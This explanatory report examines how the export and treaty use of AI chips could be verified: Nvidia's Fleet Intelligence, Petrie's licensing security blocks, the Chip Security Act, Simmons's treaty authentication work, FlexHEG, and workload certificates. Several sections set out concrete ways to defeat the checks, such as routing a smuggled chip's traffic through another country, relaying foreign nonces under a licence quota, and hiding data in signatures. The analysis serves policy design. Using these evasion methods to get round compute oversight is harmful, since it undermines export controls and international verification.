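### What location checks would cost

Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than another $1 million. For comparison, $12.5 million is half a percent of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers as landmarks, so an agency might not have to buy its own.

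In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared location checks of this kind with physical inspections. It concluded that the checks were more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections. A landmark can test another thousand chips for almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel to each site. Inspections are still useful because only an inspector can find a dummy with a stolen key.

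Investigating failed location checks may cost more than the landmarks themselves. If a million chips have to answer every day and one in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, such as maintenance or a slow network, somebody has to look into 1,000 failures a day. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is already short of resources. It could pursue only chips that have been silent for a week, but that would give a smuggler a week's head start.

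### Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's inventory tool

Nvidia already has software that keeps an inventory of GPUs. In December 2025 it announced an optional service that data-centre operators could install to monitor the health of their chips. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its chip-verification tool compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States must use the tool to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs but didn't name the providers. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security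 and export control programs*, suggests that the rule could affect the Dutch-based company Nebius and Australia's IREN, which had already given Nvidia feedback on an early version.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It collects several kinds of information, and the GPU signs only some of it:

| Information | Where the agent gets it | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
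| Measurements of firmware and configuration | The GPU's attestation report | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | Nvidia's monitoring software on the server | Nvidia describes no signature |
| Processor, memory, disk and network use | The server's operating system | No |
| Site, or "compute zone" | Apparently the operator's own grouping at enrolment | Nvidia describes no signature |

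According to Nvidia, the agent in the standard service streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail daily or on request. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users.

The agent can work without Nvidia's cloud, however. Documentation published with the source code describes an offline mode that writes data to local files and an option to send the data to other compatible servers (Nvidia, 2026). An operator who only wants to monitor their own machines can therefore keep the data to themselves. An export agency could require operators to send the data to a government server. If the data included the signed reports as well as the readings, the agency could check the reports with its own verifier.

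Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but attestation doesn't work on them there, so the service can identify them only by unsigned readings. This is a limit of the service, since an H100 can sign a report. It matters to an export agency because many Hopper chips are still in use, and an operator who has sold some could edit the readings to keep them in the inventory.

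### What an operator could hide from Fleet Intelligence

Since the agent runs on the operator's server and its source code is public, the operator can change what it sends. Nvidia described this as an advantage in its first announcement, which promised "customer managed and customizable" telemetry. It does help an honest operator, but it also lets a dishonest one fake temperature readings for a missing Hopper chip.

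An operator who can't forge a Blackwell chip's signature can still move the chip. Suppose he ships 500 of his 1,000 Blackwell GPUs to China, installs the agent there, and routes its traffic through his data centre in Malaysia. Every GPU still signs its daily report and passes verification. The agent reports the same compute zone as before, and its traffic comes from a Malaysian IP address.

A timing check would expose the move, but Nvidia's description of the general release doesn't mention one. According to the news site Infobae, Nvidia had told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but had not said whether it would work against smuggling. If the tool gets the country from an internet address, a rented connection is enough to fake the location. The official should ask how the tool determines the country and make sure that the operator doesn't pick the nonces.

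The move would leave one trace, a gap in the chips' signing records, because a GPU can't sign while it is on a ship. If 500 chips all had gaps of several days in the same week, that would justify a visit.

Fleet Intelligence also covers only chips that somebody enrols. To notice chips that never arrive, Nvidia or the agency has to compare the inventory with a complete list of sales. That list may have gaps, and the comparison can't reveal chips that are missing from it. Bloomberg has reported that Nvidia's disclosures to the US government about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over alleged smuggling and says that it complies with export controls. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was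 diverting chips to China (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### Licences that a chip checks

Location checks and inventories tell the official that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless someone keeps approving it. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each one controls something simple that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right, and works like this:

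1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip sends it out, probably through its owner, to a licensing body.
3. The licensing body signs the nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit and adds a set amount to its allowance.
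5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops again.

This reverses the usual roles in attestation. The chip is the verifier, and the government or other licensing body must authenticate itself to the chip. The chip picks the nonce so that nobody can reuse an old licence.

The chip holds only a public key, so an operator with physical access won't find a secret by opening it. He would have to alter the circuits instead, disabling most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

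Each licence allows a set number of operations, so the chip needs no clock to enforce it. A smuggler could make a licence last longer by running the chip slowly. But the chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so it arrives in another country with none left.

### The power to stop chips

Anyone who can use the licensing body's private key can run any chip that has the matching public key. Withholding the body's signature would stop all of these chips, and if every copy of the private key is destroyed, they become useless once their allowances run out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to protect against loss, and using a group of independent custodians to protect against theft.

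The number of custodians who must sign a licence determines who has power over the chips. If a licence needs signatures from any three of five custodians, blocking it takes three refusals. If it needs four signatures, two custodians can block it. If it needs all five, any one of them can shut down every chip by not signing. Requiring more signatures makes unauthorised use harder, but it also makes it easier for a few people to stop authorised use.

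The custodians can't approve each licence by hand. If a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day, the licensing body would have to make 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The key would have to be kept in machines that sign automatically, which are much more exposed than a safe that staff open four times a year. The custodians could instead approve monthly quotas for each customer, as a maker's staff could for factory certificates. The chip could also hash its nonces together in a tree, so that one signature covers them all, though each block would need extra circuitry to check its place in the tree.

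The theft of a licensing key would be hard to recover from. The matching public key is part of the chip's circuit, so neither an attacker nor the licensing body can replace it. The thief could then license every chip with that public key for as long as the chips last. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit how many chips one stolen key can unlock.

The licensing body can also be deceived about where its licences go. In the main design, a nonce is a random number that doesn't prove which chip generated it. An operator with a quota for 1,000 chips could sell 999 of them abroad, have the buyers send him their nonces, and pass these on as his own. The quota limits how many chips can run, but it doesn't keep them in Malaysia. To keep them there, the licensing body would have to demand that each chip sign its request with a device key and answer a landmark in time,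 so the scheme would depend on the device key after all.

Petrie also describes blocks that use shared secrets, in case a quantum computer breaks the public-key method. These blocks bring back central key storage, because the licensing body needs a copy of each block's secret to write its licences. One version uses no cryptography. The block and the licensing body share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence must contain. After five years of monthly licences and some restarts, an attacker who kept every licence might know half the bits, so a typical nonce would require 25 bits the attacker doesn't know. Petrie calculates that trying every combination at one guess a second would take about a year.

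However, an attacker could keep restarting the chip until it issued an unusually easy nonce. About one nonce in 6,500 requires 12 unknown bits or fewer, so if he could get a new nonce every second, he could find one of these and guess the unknown bits in about three hours. Limiting how often the block issues a new nonce would help more than adding a delay after each guess.

### Licensing with existing chips

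Security blocks require a new chip design, which takes years to reach the market. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that uses chips' existing security hardware. This would be the fastest to introduce, but a physical attacker might have to defeat only one component. Whoever holds the firmware-signing key can also sign a version that skips the licence check, so a government that ran the licensing body would control the chips only as long as the maker, or a thief with the maker's key, allowed it.

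The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has studied this approach for a narrower purpose. It calls the approach offline licensing, because someone can carry a licence to a chip that has no internet connection. RAND considered it as a feature that might exempt a chip from export controls. The buyer would get an otherwise unavailable chip and accept that the licence might lapse. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain, in which tighter controls apply only to less secure chips. Petrie also considers theft and emergencies, including the discovery that a common way of developing AI has become dangerous. A buyer who accepted a licence tied to one export rule might be less willing to accept a general off-switch.

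### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States may soon require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

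The reporter Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to keep all three in the final package with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, before the Act could become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's text of March 2026 would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those in the original bill:

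| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | Rule within 180 days | Rule within one year |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce imposes stronger mechanisms | Required | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

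If the Act passes in December 2026 with these deadlines, chips may not need stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

The operative passages that Rehman quotes allow a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an operator might know when to expect the auditors and prepare. The passages don't mention keys, certificates or who should run the verifier.

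According to Infobae, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the bill also accepts sworn statements from companies. Export lawyers may call such a statement an attestation, but no chip signs it. A manager declares that the chips are where they should be, and the government can prosecute him if he lies. The threat of prosecution deters people who have something to lose in the United States, but a smuggler who plans to close his shell company soon has little reason to fear it. Officials also can't tell from the statement itself whether it is false. Commerce would choose among the permitted mechanisms, so the law could lead to timed signatures from every chip or only to sworn statements.

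The duty to report may be stricter than the choice of mechanism. The March text covers cases in which the mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stops responding would count, even without evidence of smuggling. The same text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Without that record, the official can compare the reports only with the companies' own lists.

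The Act would not introduce chip licences like Petrie's. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Companies could presumably add such mechanisms voluntarily.

Shao (2026), in a law journal note, calls the bill well-intentioned but poorly framed and argues that its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm the US chip industry without making anyone safer. The ambiguity usefully lets Commerce adopt better methods without a new law, but it also gives companies a reason to argue for the weakest mechanism that fits the wording.

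### The dispute over whether it can be done

The chip industry has argued that the bill's requirements may not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae.

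Nvidia went further in private, according to former congressional staff, who told Semafor that in 2025 the company had said locating chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool, as Freedom Bunker relays. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the matter in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives replied in effect that of course they could do it. He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have told different people different things or changed its position.

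Nvidia's actions have since weakened the claim that the technology doesn't exist. The company demonstrated location software privately in 2025, and a year later it required some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Chips that were on sale before the bill was proposed can sign a nonce, and a timing check otherwise needs only a server with a clock.

How easy it is to fool tracking depends on how the tracking works. An operator needs only an afternoon to fool software that trusts an internet address, but to fool a timed signature, the operator has to extract a key from every chip to be moved. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that they are still a powerful and cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have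 to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. That seems right for smugglers who want to resell working chips at a profit, but a state that wanted a few hundred chips badly enough could pay for the laboratory needed to extract their keys.

Foster wants more than location checks. When he was planning a bill in May 2025, he was already considering a way to stop chips from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. He now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and each would have to verify it before connecting. The Chip Security Act can leave key custody to the companies, but a licensing law would have to specify who holds the key that keeps the chips running.

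## Attestation between states that do not trust each other

An American export official can rely on Nvidia for many things because Nvidia has to obey American law. That same obligation is a problem for a Chinese inspector who checks an American data centre under some future treaty. Nvidia designed the chips, certified their keys, signed their firmware and published the reference values, and the government she is inspecting can give Nvidia orders. If every signature verifies, she knows that the chips are in a state Nvidia approves of, which doesn't help her if she suspects Nvidia.

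The operator of a Chinese data centre that runs Nvidia chips doesn't doubt that they are genuine, but may worry that someone else can access or control them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that allow remote access or control.

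Nvidia may well be right, but attestation can't prove it. A measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show what it does, and it wouldn't reveal a circuit hidden in the silicon. Even an operator who believed Nvidia about today's chips could reasonably question the next firmware update.

### Simmons and the seismic sensors

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, faced a similar problem in the early 1970s with a much simpler device. A proposed ban on nuclear tests would have put American seismic sensors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, as host, could try to alter the data. The United States, as monitor, could try to send other information, such as the results of spying.

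Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes how he and his colleagues at Sandia tried to stop the Soviets from forging sensor data. They couldn't encrypt the data, because the Soviets had to be able to read it, and in 1972 nobody had yet published a public-key method. As a compromise, the sensor computed a short code from the whole message and a shared secret key, then sent the message in the clear with the code attached.

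The code looked random to the Soviets, so it might have contained a hidden message. The Soviets couldn't have the key in advance, because they could then have forged data. The Americans would therefore hand over each key after receiving the data it protected, and the Soviets would recompute the code. To hide a message in the code, the Americans would have needed a key that turned the real data into exactly the code they wanted, and finding one would have been as hard as breaking the cipher.

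The host still had to trust the monitor until the key arrived. Using a new key for each block of data could cut the wait to a satellite round trip, about half a second. But Simmons (1985) points out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a shared key can't eliminate the wait, because a host who can check the code in advance can also forge it.

Public-key signatures solved this problem. The sensor would sign its data with a private key that it erased if anyone opened the package. The Soviets would have the public key and could hold each message in a buffer until they had checked it. Every message would include the station's number, the time and a running count to prevent replays.

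However, the Americans knew the private key because they had installed it. If a sensor recorded a Soviet test and the United States took the data to the United Nations, the Soviets could say that the Americans had forged it. This would matter if the United States wanted to convince anyone else, though Simmons notes that it wouldn't if the United States only wanted to decide for itself whether to leave the treaty.

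The Sandia team considered building one key from secret contributions by the host, the monitor and an arbiter, so that none of them would know the result. The logic was sound, but the team gave up the idea because trusting the equipment was difficult in practice. The machine that combines the contributions has the whole key, so all three parties would have to trust whoever built it.

They chose a chain of three signing devices instead. Each party builds its own device, puts in a private key that only it knows, and gives the others the public key. The data passes through all three. This has several consequences:

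- No party can forge data alone, because it lacks the other two keys.
- The host can't disown an incriminating record by publishing its own private key, because that key accounts for only one of the three signatures.
- If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor can still tell genuine data from false data, but it may be unable to convince outsiders.

The three devices can use different signature methods, which is a useful precaution in case one method is broken. In the week after Simmons presented his 1985 paper, another researcher broke one of the two signature methods it discussed.

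In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons concludes that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and that the parties could forge data undetected only if all of them colluded. He calls this a complete technical solution, but he assumes that the only way to deceive is to manipulate the data, which means the sensor itself must be trustworthy. That's reasonable for a seismometer, since the two sides can put another one next to it and compare readings. On an AI chip, the "sensor" is the firmware and circuitry that report what the chip is doing. If they misreport the chip's work, the parties' signatures would only authenticate the false report.

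### Messages hidden in signatures

In 1978 the United States considered a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that the scheme needed signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans couldn't forge. He discovered that such signatures could carry hidden messages, and ten bits would be enough to identify a silo.

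The signer can hide a message in a signature by using the message as its "random" number. In the example with powers of 2, the chip's private key was 7, the challenge was 3 and the answer was 4. Someone who knows the private key can subtract 3 × 7 from 4 to get −17, which is 5 modulo 11, the chip's secret random number. If the chip chose that number on purpose, they have recovered the message. The signature looks normal to everyone else and passes every check. The same method works with ECDSA.

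A data centre's operator therefore has his own reason to care who holds the device keys. With a 384-bit key, dishonest firmware could put up to 48 bytes into each signature that anyone with a copy of the key could read. Leaking a one-terabyte AI model this way would take about 20 billion signatures. But a spy who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only the 32-byte encryption key, which fits into one signature.

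States could close this channel by agreeing on a signing method that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding, so that the signer has no random number to choose.

### How the test-ban organisation manages its keys

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs its monitoring network, with 337 stations planned worldwide. Sandia researchers worked on the network's data security in the 1990s. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended authenticating the data at all critical stations. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed a public-key system much like those that companies use.

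Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how monitoring stations authenticate their data. A security token at the station generates the key pair. The operator sends the public key to the certificate authority of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which publishes a certificate. The station then signs its data with ECDSA. The data centre in Vienna and the member states' own data centres can both check the signatures, using revocation lists. The Vienna centre doesn't use data that fails this check to detect events. The CTBTO also signs the commands it sends to stations.

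This scheme uses one signature and one certificate authority, so it is simpler than Simmons's chain. The people who run a station usually work for an institution in the host country, so the state being monitored has custody of the token. The token may keep them from copying the key, but it cannot verify that the data came from a sensor that had not been tampered with.

The organisation has other protections against false data. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's status along with its data. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the host must let the organisation's staff in to check the equipment and the communication links. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A state that faked its own station's data would still have to explain why stations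 in other countries had recorded an explosion. Compute oversight has no such natural cross-check, because chips in one country don't detect what chips in another are calculating.

Managing keys for a treaty is also a continuing job. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* advertises a course in April 2026 on generating key pairs and installing certificates. The same month, CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited bids to replace the whole certificate system, including its hardware security modules, by 31 October 2026 and to support the new system until the end of 2031. Bidders' equipment had to come from states that have signed the treaty, which include the United States, Russia and China. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar rule about who may supply the hardware that holds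 its keys.

### Several certificates for one chip

The easiest way to involve a second state is to have it certify chips that already exist. American and Chinese officials could meet at a warehouse, challenge every chip with their own nonces, and each issue a certificate for the chip's device key. A data-centre company can use the same procedure to certify its own chips, but here the governments issue the certificates.

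A second signatory adds trust if the verifier requires both certificates, because a thief would then need both issuing keys to forge credentials for a nonexistent chip. If the verifier accepts either certificate, each new authority adds another key that a thief could use alone. Browsers have this problem because they accept a website certificate from any authority they trust, as the DigiNotar break-in showed.

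Even under the stricter rule, the benefit soon runs out. Suppose each authority has a 1 percent chance of losing its issuing key to a thief, and there's a 2 percent chance that the chip itself is dishonest, all independently:

| Authorities that must all certify the chip | Chance that a false proof passes |
|---|---|
| One | 2.98 percent |
| Two | 2.01 percent |
| Ten | 2.00 percent |

The second certificate removes nearly all the risk from stolen issuing keys. Adding more certificates does not reduce the 2 percent, because they all certify the same device key in the same chip. If the factory kept a copy of that key, the copy works with every certificate. If the maker signs firmware that produces false reports, those reports still carry both governments' endorsement.

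In Simmons's chain, each party's device signs the data. With several certificates, each party signs only a statement about the chip's identity, and the chip alone signs everything after that. Letting both governments contribute secret numbers to the device key wouldn't help much either. Neither government would know the key, but the chip would contain it, and one state's company would have designed the chip. Sandia gave up the combined key for this kind of reason.

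### FlexHEG, a jointly controlled guard

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that rival powers would struggle to find a third party they both trust with deep access to their AI work. They propose building a device to fill that role. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data and sign claims about the AI chip's work. Many such devices could jointly confirm, for example, that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

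The guarantee processor's design would be public, so Chinese and American engineers could study it equally closely. Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which the processor controls the AI chip's data path, because verification then doesn't require trust in what happens inside the AI chip, and Nvidia could keep that chip's design closed.

The enclosure would be tamper-responsive, so opening it would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This addresses part of the Chinese regulator's concern. Arms-control engineers have worked on similar devices. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia monitoring sensor that signs its data at the source, numbers each message and destroys its private key when it detects tampering.

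A FlexHEG device would accept a firmware update only if enough parties named in advance had approved it. Suppose five states have a vote and an update needs four. No single state could then add a backdoor. But Petrie and Aarne also allow updates to change the rules for later updates, so four states could remove the fifth's vote. And if the devices stop working without regular updates, which Petrie and colleagues suggest might come every three months, any two of the five states could shut down every chip by refusing to approve them, as the custodians of a licensing key could. An operator who feared an American off-switch might not be much reassured by one that needs two governments. States could avoid this by using the devices only for verification, with no power to stop the chip.

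A state could still cheat in two ways. The state where the guarantee processors are made could build something different from the published design, so Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. A state that owns the chips might also defeat the enclosure, as Petrie and Aarne fear, then extract the key and use it to sign anything in that device's name.

FlexHEG is still a proposal with several technical problems to solve. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that AI chips with the hardware built in would displace older chips at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work. If a maker had started when their report appeared in April 2025, this would happen between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker. For instance, a modified network card could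 hold the guarantee processor, although an attacker might find it easier to separate from the chip.

### Certificates for workloads

A treaty on AI would probably limit what states do with their chips as well as how many they have. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to identify the models, data and code behind large AI projects without exposing them. One option is a workload certificate backed by the chip's security hardware.

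Such a certificate could contain hashes of the program, the training data, and the model before and after the run, all signed by the chip. Each run starts with the previous run's final model, so that model's hash appears in both certificates. An inspector could therefore trace a deployed model's hash back through the certificates to the start of training. If a certificate is missing, she has no record of some of the training. She never sees the model itself, but she can ask for an agreed safety test on the model with that hash.

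A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, however. A program that its owner declares to be a weather forecast might contain concealed code for training an AI model. Baker and colleagues list verifying workloads despite such disguises as an unsolved research problem, and they call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge. Whoever signs the chip's firmware could make it certify a run that never happened, and the hashes would still be consistent with one another. An operator who can't sign firmware could instead run the forbidden part on undeclared chips, so the certificates can rule out forbidden work only if the inventory of chips is complete.

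Some necessary chip features, such as secure boot and confidential computing, are already common. The workload check that would use them isn't ready, and Baker and colleagues say insecure AI chips may need replacing.

### Doing without trusted chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a draft treaty that doesn't depend on chips both sides trust. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. States would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where an international agency could monitor it. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheater would have to hide a larger cluster to finish sooner.

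The agency could use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and it could rerun some declared work on its own computers. Nuclear inspections work similarly. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes, and inspectors then check the declarations.

This approach treats Chinese and American chips alike and does not depend on anyone's firmware-signing key, but it does depend on finding all the chips. A state that diverts some at the factory, or had a secret stock before the treaty began, could cheat without forging anything. The agency's access is also far more intrusive than a signature check, and its staff could learn commercial or military secrets. Most of the tools exist, but no agency has combined them to oversee AI chips on this scale.

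| | Several certificates | FlexHEG | Workload certificates | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the hardware | The chip's usual maker | The usual maker for the AI chip, a monitored supply chain for the rest | The chip's usual maker | Any maker |
| Who certifies it | Each state | Authorities that the treaty names | The maker, and states if they wish | The agency, through its inventory |
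| Who updates it | The maker | An agreed number of stakeholders | The maker | The maker, with little effect on the checks |
| Who checks | Anyone with the public keys | The same | Inspectors, who also need the declarations | The agency |
| What one cheating party could fake | The maker: all reports from a chip | The owner: claims from a device whose key it has extracted | The firmware signer: a whole training history | The host: its declaration, by hiding chips |
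| Maturity | Feasible now on chips that accept outside certificates | Proposal | Partly available, with unsolved problems | Known tools, new combination |

### Opening the chip, adding a device, watching the network

Extra signatures can't correct a chip that produces false reports, so a suspicious state needs evidence from outside the chip. It could start by having inspectors take apart a few chips picked at random, scan their circuits layer by layer and compare them with the maker's design. If a backdoor is part of the design, every chip has it, so inspecting one chip is enough in principle to find it.

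A hidden circuit would be hard to find, because one the size of one of Petrie's security blocks would be only one part in two million of an H100. Baker and colleagues list automatic comparison of scans with designs as a research problem. The maker would also have to hand over its design, which Nvidia is very unlikely to do for a Chinese agency. Both difficulties shrink if inspectors need to scan only a small, open guarantee processor.

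A second device, built by the other state, would restore Simmons's chain. Each state could supply a box that hashes the traffic to and from the chips and signs the hash. If the two hashes differ, something is wrong, so neither state can falsify the record alone.

The analogy fails on secrecy, because both sides could read everything the seismic sensor sent, whereas an AI company can't let a rival's box pass on the company's model. But the host knows its own traffic, so it could compute the expected hash and hold back the box's output until the two matched. If the signature method also allows only one valid signature for each hash, the box can't hide a message in its output. The host would still have to shield the box so that it couldn't transmit by radio or through the timing of its replies.

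Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring the network between chips with taps that both sides have vetted. The taps would record traffic so that it could be compared confidentially with the declared workload. A typical H100 server has a 50-gigabyte-a-second network link for each chip, so 10,000 chips could produce 500 terabytes a second, far too much to keep. The taps would have to hash all of it and save only random segments. Inspectors could then rerun the corresponding calculations on a small trusted cluster. As with sampling chips, checking a few hundred random segments would very probably reveal a mismatch in 1 percent of the traffic.

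Power meters are cruder but their readings are harder to dispute. If a state declares 10,000 H100s idle and the meter shows 7 megawatts, the chips are running at full power. The meter can't easily show whether they are training a new model or serving an old one.

### How far to rely on the chips

One reason to build verification into chips is that they handle the model, data and code directly, whereas readings from a power meter or network tap only allow inferences about them. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip functions could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Chips also help with secrecy, because a state that would never let foreign inspectors read its programs might let a processor release a signed yes or no. Signature checks also scale better than inspections. Finally, customers who want to protect their models are already paying for much of the technology, so a treaty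 that could use features from ordinary products wouldn't need to wait for governments to design and fund a special device.

One objection to relying on attestation between rival states is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so at least one side would have to trust hardware from the other side or its allies. The inspected state would also have the chips in its own buildings, with state laboratories and as much time as it wants to attack them. If it extracts a key from one chip, the same method may work on every chip of that model. New hardware takes years to replace old hardware, and a treaty would have to account for the older chips in the meantime. China has pressed its companies to buy domestic chips, so an American design might not reach the data centres that matter most to American inspectors. Giving outsiders more control over a chip also makes it more reasonable to object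 that the chip has a backdoor.

For an agreement in the next few years, the case against relying on attestation seems stronger. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, so the two states could begin with those before their engineers agree about the chips.
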